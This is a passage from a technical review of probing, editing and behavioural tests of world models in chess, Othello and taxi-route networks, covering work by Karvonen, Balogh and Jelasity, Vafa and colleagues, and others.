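### Editing pieces and playing strength

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) probed and edited networks with 8 and 16 layers that he had trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks read and predicted the games one character at a time, in the standard notation that players use, which gives the kind of piece and its destination (Nf3 for a knight moving to f3). The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. It scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which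 has an Elo rating (a measure of strength calculated from results) of roughly 1300.

Linear probes with mine/yours labels identified the contents of each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy in the larger network and 99.1 per cent in the smaller. In untrained networks they reached about 75 per cent. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 of 16 in the larger network and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller.

For each edit, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. He then drew five moves from the network in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. In the larger network, the edit raised the share of moves that were legal on that board from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent.

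Only 85.4 per cent of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6 per cent were legal on the edited board but illegal on the original. An example would be a queen moving to the square that the deleted pawn still occupies on the original board, because the later layers treated that square as empty. These results count against the objection that the edit merely discourages the network from moving the deleted piece and leaves the rest of its board representation unchanged. However, the edits also made other pieces less distinct to the probe.

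Karvonen also looked for a representation of the players' strength, which the moves indicate only indirectly. A linear probe distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent in an untrained network. He then computed a skill direction by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Subtracting this direction from the activations reduced the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6 to 11.9 per cent. Adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3 per cent.

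The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The network scored 16.7 per cent without an edit, 43.2 per cent with the skill direction added, and 42.2 per cent with a direction taken from the probe. The probe had classified 99.4 per cent of such games as the work of weak players. This label has no true value to match, because nobody chose the opening moves. It still seems faithful, since the network continued these games badly and played much better when the edit raised the represented skill.

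### Soundness

A network that makes legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time in ordinary games may still make illegal ones in games that ordinary players would never play. Balogh and Jelasity's stricter standard, soundness, requires the network to choose a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be continued. Testing can refute soundness with a single counterexample but can never prove it. Soundness does not require the network to give every legal move a reasonable probability. That would be too strict, because there are proofs that no learner can in general recover an exact set of rules from examples alone, even when the rules are quite simple. Learning to produce only valid sequences, as soundness requires, is possible in theory.

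They trained 24 networks with the same 12-layer design on games written in Toshniwal and colleagues' notation. The six training sets were 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games; 500,000 high-quality games; 8 million games played by Stockfish against engines of varying strength; and 16 million human games from Lichess. On each set, they trained one network to predict the next token and another to give equal probability to every legal continuation. They then trained a second network of each kind with a linear board probe attached, so that it learned to predict moves and make the board readable at the same time.

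On unseen games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity had each network play Black against five computer opponents. The opponents made only legal moves and won if the network made an illegal one or wrongly predicted that the game was over. Each network played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings taken from its own training data. The table gives the opponents' success rates against two networks trained in the usual way. The last column is for games that began with 60 random moves, 30 by each player.

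| How the opponent chooses its move | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The move that the network finds most probable | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| The move that the network finds least probable | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| The move that makes the probe's board most wrong | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
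| The move after which an illegal reply is most probable | 97.2% | just under 39% | 86.4% |

None of the 24 networks is sound. The opponent in the last row looks one move ahead for the network's most probable illegal reply. It was the most successful opponent against every network, and it won at least 97 per cent of its games against every network trained on random play.

The network trained on human games looks much better when the opening is familiar. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it stays close to the kind of game it was trained on, where it can concentrate its probability on a few good, legal moves. Random openings lead to positions where what it learned from those games no longer guarantees a legal move. The strongest opponent's success rate rose from 66.7 per cent after 20 random opening moves to 78.5 after 40 and 86.4 after 60.

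Some of these failures have little to do with the board. About 70 per cent of the Lichess games end early, mostly because a player resigns, so predicting the end of a game that could continue often matches what people do. This accounts for most of the second row's 28.7 per cent. Many networks also broke down abruptly once a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation may be that networks of this design learn a separate vector for each position in the list, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length are never trained. An untrained vector could disrupt a good representation of the board.

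### The case against the probed board

An illegal move shows that something went wrong between the list of moves and the output, but doesn't show what. Balogh and Jelasity had a board probe for every network, so they could check whether the probed board was also wrong when a network made an illegal move. They give several reasons to think that the probed board plays little part in the network's prediction.

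When an opponent was designed to attack the probe, the probe made far more mistakes than in ordinary games. Yet against both networks in the table, this opponent caused fewer failures than one that moved at random. This is one sign that the networks may not use the board that the probe reads. If their next move depended on that board, disrupting it should have disrupted the move as well.

They also compared the gradients of two losses, one for the probe and one for the network's own output, with respect to the last layer's activation vector, from which both outputs are computed. A loss measures how wrong an output is, and its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase the loss fastest. If the two outputs relied on the same information, one would expect their gradients to overlap. The average cosine distance between them was 0.966 to 1.000 across the 24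 networks, where 1 means a right angle.

Further evidence comes from the networks trained with a probe attached. For the network trained on human games, this training raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0 to almost 100 per cent, and from 91.8 to 99.99 per cent on occupied squares, but the strongest opponent's success rate fell only from just under 39 to about 35 per cent. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the opponent's success rate didn't fall at all. *Chess-World-Model*, a 2026 benchmark, takes this kind of supervision further by having models learn to output the complete state of the game after every move. Success there would show that a model can compute the board, but the networks with attached probes suggest that a model can do so without choosing its moves accordingly.

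The most direct evidence comes from checking the network's illegal moves against the probed board. Balogh and Jelasity did this for the illegal moves made against the opponent that attacks the probe. The paper defines the resulting ratio in two opposite ways, as the share of these moves that are also illegal on the probed board in the text, and as the share that are legal there in the caption. The caption must be right, because the ratios are low and the argument holds only if the probe disagrees with the network's move. On this reading, the move was illegal on the probed board in 81 to 86 per cent of cases for the three networks trained in the usual way on the largest sets of games. With a probe attached during training, the figure was 95 to 98 per cent.

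The readout was usually right when the network's output was wrong. This is the clearest known example of a readout that matches the world better than it matches the network, and it looks like case 4 in the scheme for D5, where the probe's readout is true but the network does not use it. Anyone relying on the probe to warn of an illegal move would usually have seen a correct board and had no warning.

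The same figures could also mean that the network had the board right but misapplied the rules. Only two of the error types that Balogh and Jelasity distinguish clearly indicate a wrong board, moving a piece from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors were others, such as moving a blocked piece, failing to answer a check, jumping over a piece, or placing the king next to the other king. A player who sees every piece correctly can still overlook a check. If the network made mistakes of this sort, the probe was both true and faithful, and the fault lay in a later step.

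A comparison of legal moves has the same ambiguity. Balogh and Jelasity listed the moves allowed by the true board, the moves allowed by the probed board and the moves to which the network gave at least 1 per cent probability. The two board-based lists agreed with each other better than either agreed with the network's list. In networks trained on the games of good players, part of the gap must come from legal moves that the network treats as bad. But a gap also remained in networks trained to give all legal moves equal probability, where that explanation does not apply. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that it would be better to build probes that represent what the network "knows" than to train them on the truth.

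### Why the edits worked anyway

Karvonen changed a network's moves by editing the board that a probe reads, which should be impossible if the network doesn't use that board to make its predictions. Davis and colleagues made similar edits in another chess network and succeeded 88 per cent of the time. But the experiments differ in several ways, and the most important difference is probably the layer.

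Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. After it, the network only rescales the activations and computes each token's score as a weighted sum of them. The vocabulary has about 70 tokens, so the scores can depend on at most about 70 of the activation vector's 768 dimensions. Board information in the other dimensions can no longer affect the prediction. A network that uses board information has already turned it into a choice of move by this point, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy.

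Karvonen's own results also support this. In the 8-layer network, he also edited one layer at a time and measured how often the moves were legal on the edited board. Without any edit, 41.0 per cent of moves were legal on that board.

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| First | 7.7% |
| Second | 23.0% |
| Third | 47.6% |
| Fourth | 73.4% |
| Fifth | 85.5% |
| Sixth | 77.2% |
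| Seventh | 56.8% |
| Eighth (last) | 42.5% |

Editing the fifth layer works nearly as well as editing several layers, but editing the last layer does almost nothing. An experimenter who tried only the last layer would have concluded, like Balogh and Jelasity, that the probed board has no causal role.

The notation may matter too. They probed the activations only after a complete move, when the next token in UCI is a starting square. To predict that square, the network needs to know which pieces can move. Where each piece can go matters mainly one token later, and they did not probe there. In Karvonen's notation, the network has to predict the kind of piece first. Their probes also used the labels "white" and "black", which in Othello made a linear representation look nonlinear. This could explain why a probe trained after the network was right about only 91.8 per cent of the squares with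 pieces.

A gradient is weaker evidence than an edit. It describes the effect of a very small change, and the gradient of the probe's loss combines all 64 squares, with most of the weight on those where the probe's prediction is wrong or uncertain. The gradient of the network's loss depends partly on which of several legal moves a player chose. The two gradients can therefore be at right angles even if the network uses the location of every piece. An edit makes a large change to one chosen square, and its effect is easy to see, but a change that large may produce activations that never occur naturally.

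This evidence does not refute the claim that the networks are unsound, or show that they use the board in every position. Karvonen did not test edits in games designed to make a network fail. The later layers may rely on the board in ordinary positions but on something else in unusual ones.

Researchers could settle most of this by training mine/yours probes at every layer of the networks Balogh and Jelasity have released, both after complete moves and after starting squares, and editing one piece at a time at each layer. The score should count only moves that are legal on either the original or the edited board, but not both. If the edits work in the middle layers and fail in the last, the two sets of results are compatible. If they fail everywhere, the notation or the training must explain the difference, and training the same network on the same games in both notations would help show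 which.

The more informative half would use games in which the network made an illegal move. If the middle-layer probe shows a wrong board on which the move would be legal, the network has misrepresented the position, and correcting the square in its activations should restore a legal move. If the probe shows the true board, the experimenter could edit the squares that make the move illegal, such as by deleting the piece that blocks it. If the network's probabilities then change as they do after similar edits in ordinary positions, the network is using the board but misapplying the rules. If they don't change, the probe is reading a board that the network does not use in that position.

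### A second ground truth: the value of a move

Besides the position itself, researchers can compare a network with the position's result under best play by both sides, which is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A move is a mistake if it makes this result worse for the player. *Endgame tablebases* list the exact result for every position with up to a certain small number of pieces. For positions with more pieces, there are only chess engines, which find strong moves but, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out, without an absolute guarantee of their quality.

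Researchers can show that a chess engine's evaluation is wrong without knowing the correct one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network, by comparing its evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image, or the positions before and after a forced move. If two evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, but matching evaluations can share the same error.

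A network's own judgement can also be unclear. Leela's network has a policy output, which assigns each move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the result. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a position with a forced win in which the policy output gave 50.4 per cent to a move that loses. The value output put the chance of winning after the correct move at 90.3 per cent. A readout of "the best move according to the network" could match one output and contradict the other.

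### New concepts from AlphaZero

A network that plays better than any person might contain chess knowledge that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network also has a policy and a value output, which a search uses to explore possible continuations. Schut and colleagues could not train ordinary probes, because no true labels exist for concepts that nobody has thought of.

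They used the search to supply the contrast instead. For a given position, let zₜ⁺ be the activations at step t of the line that AlphaZero chose and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same step of an inferior line. The concept is the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the alternative at each step, or at most as strong for plans that avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, keeps most of them at zero. Schut and colleagues looked for difficult ideas in positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training preferred different moves.

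Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier version of the network improved on new examples of it after training on others. It also had to be novel, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than activations from human games could.

Schut and colleagues then showed examples to four leading grandmasters. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the smallest improvement was a single puzzle. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group to show how much they would have gained from studying AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, and the later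 puzzles may have been easier.

"Correct" here means the move that AlphaZero chose. The study compares the readout with the network and measures how well people can learn to predict the network's moves, but it does not independently check whether the network is right about chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its moves are probably good, but they may not be the only good ones. In one puzzle, the grandmaster objected that AlphaZero's move was one of many that led to a draw and, against a human opponent, the worst of them. A tablebase would count all those moves as equally correct, but the study's scoring accepts only AlphaZero's.

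The evidence that AlphaZero uses the concepts is also indirect. For 14 strategic themes already known to people, Schut and colleagues added the theme's vector to the activations and found that the network could solve more puzzles on that theme. They do not report the same test for the new concepts. The vectors for the new concepts distinguish the lines AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, but a vector could do so by tracking some consequence of the choice.

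### Tracing a missed checkmate

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), made both comparisons on a recent Leela network without its search. This is not the group that studied Othello-GPT's neurons. Such networks are strong even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) cites a program that used only Leela's policy output and reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a new transformer design added over 100 Elo points to Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

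The network that Lin and colleagues studied receives the board as input, so it does not need to compute where the pieces are. The readouts of interest describe what follows from the position, such as which squares a rook defends. To obtain these readouts, Lin and colleagues approximated each component of the network with a sparse one, similar to a sparse autoencoder, and interpreted the resulting features from the squares where they were most active.

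They tested some of these interpretations by writing a rule for each feature and applying it to real positions. A feature for the player's own pawns was active on exactly the right squares. A feature for squares from which the opposing queen threatens checkmate was less reliable. The rule held in 67 per cent of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active on only 10 per cent of the squares that satisfied the rule. Such low coverage may mean that the feature stands for something more specific than its label.

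Lin and colleagues compared the readouts with the network by changing features and observing the move probabilities. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, so the move's value is clear without a tablebase or an engine. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave to a pawn capture on g7.

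The mate works because Black's rook does not defend h7. One feature represents the squares that the rook defends, and it was correctly inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3 per cent. This effect is evidence that the original readout was faithful as well as true.

White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, made the network less likely to choose the mating move. Removing the contribution of the own-pawn feature on that square raised the move's probability to 90.6 per cent, almost the same as removing the pawn itself from the board (91.7 per cent). The feature correctly represented the pawn but contributed to the wrong choice, so checking every feature against the board would not have revealed the problem.

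Their explanation is that the network overvalues White's defences and so becomes less sensitive to an immediate win. The pawn's influence on the decision is well established, but this explanation is less secure. The edit raised the mating move's score before conversion to probabilities from 2.04 to 3.53, but it lowered the scores of the two main alternatives by more, from 2.26 to −0.79 and from 1.95 to −2.24. Much of the mating move's gain in probability therefore came from the drop in the other moves' scores. When they directly changed a feature related to queen exchanges, which they propose as a step between the pawn and the decision, the probability of mate rose by only 3.6 percentage points. Most of the route from the pawn to the decision remains unexplained.

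## Testing a network's grasp of state from its behaviour

In the chess experiments, an accurate board probe was weak evidence that the network based its moves on the right board. Behavioural tests need only the network's outputs and the exact rules of the domain, not the activations. They check whether the outputs depend on the state as the rules require. The soundness test in chess was a behavioural test, but it looked only for illegal moves.

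### Legal moves without a board

The simplest behavioural test counts how often a network's top prediction is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect Four to show that a high score can be weak evidence of a network's grasp of state. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full.

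A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves were, has no information about the board. But if n is 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent, of all boards have no full column. On those boards, every move the program predicts is legal.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to every legal next move and no others. The program shows that a network can nearly meet this standard and still be far from recovering the rules. Many states allow the same next moves and differ only in what will be legal later. Suppose column 1 holds 997 discs on one board and 998 on another, and the other columns are empty. Every sequence of two moves is legal on both boards. Three more discs in column 1 will fit only on the first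 board, so a test has to look three moves ahead to distinguish them.

### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, makes this idea exact for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is legal ⇔ s₂x is legal.

If some continuation is legal after only one of two histories, the histories lead to different states. The theorem gives two ways to test a network. After histories that lead to the same state, it should allow the same continuations (*compression*). After histories that lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ as the rules require (*distinction*). A trained network gives every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens has a probability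 above a threshold ε, normally 0.01.

The compression test works as follows:

1. Choose a state and two different histories that lead to it.
2. Draw 30 continuations from the network after the first history.
3. Check whether every token in them also has a probability above ε after the second history.
4. Pass the pair only if all 30 continuations meet this condition. The score is the average pass rate.

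For distinction, choose two different states q₁ and q₂ and a history that leads to each. Let T be the set of continuations that first separate the two states: every move but the last is legal from both, and the last is legal only from q₁. On the two boards above, these are the continuations that end with the third disc in column 1. Let M be the corresponding set for the network, with "allowed by the network" in place of "legal". If L(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from q, and A(s) the set that the network allows after s, the two scores are

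recall = |T ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |T|

precision = |M ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |M|,

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

A network needs to do well on both the compression and distinction tests. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 passes every compression test, because it allows every move after every history, but its distinction recall is 0.

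### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of the origin and destination, followed by the turns as compass directions (N, SW and so on) and an end marker. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

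| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Taken alone, the first column would suggest that all three networks had learned the map, although the figures are rounded and none is perfect. The first network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of origin and destination, but it did not treat two routes to the same place as equivalent, and it could not cope with detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of its turns with other legal turns, only 8 per cent of its routes remained valid. At the same rate, all of the random-walk network's routes remained valid. With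 75 per cent of turns replaced, 74 per cent of its routes were valid, or 51 per cent if the replacement was always the legal turn that the network rated lowest.

They also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, adding a false street only when a route did not fit the real ones. The result included streets that leave an intersection in one direction and lead in another, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they randomly changed turns in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network had an incoherent map rather than a good map and occasional random errors.

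The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 needs careful interpretation because the test is very strict. Each pair is tested on thirty continuations of 80 moves, which gives it 2,400 chances to fail. If each move independently had a 0.03 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, ε, about half of all pairs would fail. The score also depends on ε. In a smaller run that varied the threshold, compression was 0.16 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at 0.01 and 0.79 at 0.0001, and distinction was still almost perfect at 0.0001. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. The two networks trained on shortest routes did badly on distinction at every threshold, so the conclusion about them is more secure.

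### Two Othello networks

The same tests separate the two networks that Li and colleagues trained on Othello.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones. The first network still completed at least 96 per cent of its games legally at every replacement rate they tried. The championship network played legally when no moves were replaced, but when 10 per cent were replaced at random, it completed only 5 per cent of its games legally.

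The compression score may make the championship network's grasp of the board look worse than it is. In random play, the best prediction depends only on the position. In human play, earlier moves also carry information about the players, and Karvonen's chess network represented players' skill. A weak but legal move might reasonably have a probability above 1 per cent after a beginner's opening and below 1 per cent after an expert's, even if both openings lead to the same board. The test would count that difference as a compression error. Differences in skill would not explain the illegal moves after detours, since those are wrong whoever is playing.

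### A network that loses its place

Behaviour alone doesn't show why a network fails. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network from the taxi study. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall mean. At the 18th of 48 layers, comparing a new activation vector with these averages identified the current intersection 99.7 per cent of the time.

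They then edited the represented position when the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's intersection and added the vector for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 tests, the network chose the move that would be right from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when they used vectors for random intersections. The network therefore uses the position that this readout finds, at least near the end of a ride.

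Beckmann and colleagues also read the position during the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the readout gave the correct intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed. In those pairs, the network went wrong later, during the continuations. Keeping both routes the same but changing the destination from at most four moves away to more than 60 reduced the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

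Their explanation is that the network's vectors for 4,516 intersections overlap because they share a small part of the activation space. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and other intersections can then influence the next move. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 remaining make up 0.1 per cent of states in ordinary rides. In Vafa and colleagues' map test, which paired distant origins and destinations, they make up 5.4 per cent of states and account for 57.4 per cent of the rides' failures.

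This also suggests why the control maps looked better. A random change to a turn is an isolated error, whereas a network that tracks its position incorrectly outputs turns that fit a different intersection, and may keep doing so for several moves.

Strengthening the signal only partly supports the explanation. When Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but compression rose only from 0.524 to 0.691. Still, it is hard to argue that the network's map is incoherent, because the map is accurate and the network sometimes fails to track its position on it.

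That defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections from them, compared with 99.6 per cent from the random-walk network. These results fit poorly with the earlier probes' accuracy of 91 and 92 per cent, although those figures come from a different kind of probe and are averaged over positions in rides, so busy intersections count for more. The compression and distinction scores had correctly identified the random-walk network as the better one, though they suggested the wrong cause for its remaining errors.

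More training helps too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks for six passes through the random walks instead of one. With ordinary next-turn training, the compression score was 0.65 and 97.0 per cent of routes were valid. Training a network to predict its own next activation vector as well as the next turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 98.7 per cent. A third network, trained to predict several turns ahead, had 97.1 per cent valid routes but a compression score of only 0.32. Compression can therefore vary widely even among networks that rarely make an illegal turn.

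### The inductive bias probe

Compression and distinction test a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, look instead at how it learns a new one. From a few examples, a learner can generalise in many ways, and the ways it favours are its *inductive bias*. A network that has learned the state of a domain should favour functions of that state. Despite its name, their *inductive bias probe* does not read activations. It works as follows:

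1. Toss a coin for each state to give it a label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 inputs, label each according to its state, and fine-tune the network on them (that is, continue its training on this small dataset).
3. Record the predictions of the fine-tuned network for other inputs.
4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new labels, 100 times in all.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The first score, R-IB, is the bias towards *respecting* state. It measures how often two inputs with the same state receive the same prediction:

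R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)).

The second, D-IB, is the bias towards *distinguishing* state. It measures how often two inputs with different states receive different predictions:

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

A network that predicts 1 for everything has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. A network that guesses at random separates different states as well as a perfect learner does, but it also separates inputs with the same state. Even a perfect learner has a D-IB of only 0.5, because two different states receive the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

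### Five positions on a line

Their simplest domain is a line of five positions. A sequence starts at position 1, and each token moves one step left (L), one step right (R) or stays put. L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 5. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, so grouping the positions by their legal moves gives three classes: {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}.

Suppose a network uses only these classes when it learns a new task, and the coin tosses give position 3 the label 0 and positions 2 and 4 the label 1. The network has to give all three the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. Over many datasets its R-IB is perfect, because inputs at the same position always receive the same prediction. But of the ten pairs of different positions, the three within the middle class always agree, and the other seven agree half the time. If all pairs are equally common, the rate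 of agreement is

(3 × 1 + 7 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65.

This gives a D-IB of 0.35, or 0.70 after rescaling.

Such a network could still contain the exact position. It would need that information to predict legal moves reliably, because a step left from the middle class leads to position 1 only if it starts from position 2. A low D-IB therefore shows only that the network does not generalise from the position, not that the position is missing.

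For every network that Vafa and colleagues trained on this domain, the top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the networks track state, since staying put is always legal and a network could score 100 per cent by predicting nothing else.

### Results on the line and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues compared five architectures. RNNs, LSTMs and the two versions of Mamba update a summary of the sequence at each token, while a transformer can directly access all earlier tokens. In the table, the first number in each cell is for a network that started fine-tuning from random weights and the second is for one that had first learned to predict moves.

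| Architecture | R-IB, five positions | D-IB, five positions | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
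| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the line, learning to predict moves improved both scores for every architecture except the transformer, whose D-IB fell slightly. The transformer also had the lowest scores after this training. In Othello, its R-IB barely changed (0.708 before training and 0.703 after) and its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624, although 99.9 per cent of its top predictions were legal. On this test, learning Othello did not make the transformer more likely to generalise according to the state of the board.

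The transformer had still learned something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks to predict three simpler properties of the position, and the transformer that had learned Othello was more accurate on all three than one starting from random weights. It reached 95.6 per cent on which colour has more discs, compared with 75.4, 96.5 per cent on whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, compared with 85.5, and 99.6 per cent on which colour is ahead along the edges, compared with 96.7.

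The difference is probably due to the labels. Each board gets a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two that have nothing in common. But Othello-GPT represents the board square by square. A learner that uses this representation will tend to give similar boards similar labels, which lowers its D-IB even if it represents every square correctly. The three simpler properties depend on the squares in a regular way, so the same kind of representation helps with them.

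The scores also vary with the amount of fine-tuning data. When the number of examples was changed from 100 to 10, the trained transformer's R-IB in Othello was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, they were 0.578 and 0.853. The inputs were limited to 210 ten-move openings and their beginnings. Vafa and colleagues chose openings that rearrange the same moves because, in a random sample, two games that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by comparing which moves the games contain.

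### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may generalise by something coarser, such as the set of legal moves. To test this, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of inputs with different states into pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves, and calculated D-IB for each group. A network that used only legal moves would score 0 on the first group and 1 on the second.

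In Othello, the transformer scored 0.458 and 0.625, and the RNN scored 0.521 and 0.798. On the line, the transformer scored 0.626 and 0.710. The first score was significantly lower than the second for every architecture in both domains, so all the networks tend to treat states with the same legal moves alike. But none of the first scores is close to 0, so the networks also separate many states that allow the same moves.

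Vafa and colleagues found further evidence for this when they fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping inside the random-walk taxi network, alongside an accurate representation of the state. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves. For 91 per cent of intersections, the network's vector was closer to the average of its own group than to any other group's, although the network could still distinguish individual intersections almost perfectly. In a smaller network followed through training, the legal moves became readable before the exact intersection did.

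They argue that this arrangement protects the network from its own errors. When it briefly confuses two intersections, they usually have similar vectors and allow the same moves, so the next move is still legal and the network can recover its position from earlier ones. Generalising by legal moves is therefore weak evidence that a network does not track the state, because the network may track the state in a format organised mainly by legal moves.

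### Poor elicitation

A network can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test doesn't draw the ability out. Researchers call the second case a failure of elicitation. The 2025 workshop paper *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that anyone who claims a network has no robust world model must either look inside it or explain why the behavioural test elicits everything the network can do. It proposes combining behavioural and internal evidence.

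The random-walk taxi network supports this objection. Its weights already contained an accurate map, and strengthening the position signal cut the number of rides with illegal moves by about two-thirds. The objection also applies to the inductive bias probe, because a short round of fine-tuning may not reveal a representation that the network has. Critics of the probe's use on simulated orbits also argue that fine-tuning damages what it is meant to measure.

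But nobody can prove that a test has elicited everything, so this demand could be used to dismiss any negative result. A negative result is credible for the networks trained on shortest routes, because they fail at every threshold, they break down after a few detours, and a readout that works well on a similar network recovers little from them. The distinction may not matter much to someone who needs directions, since a route that leaves the road because the network lost track of its position is no more useful than one from a bad map.

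### Why behaviour cannot vouch for a readout

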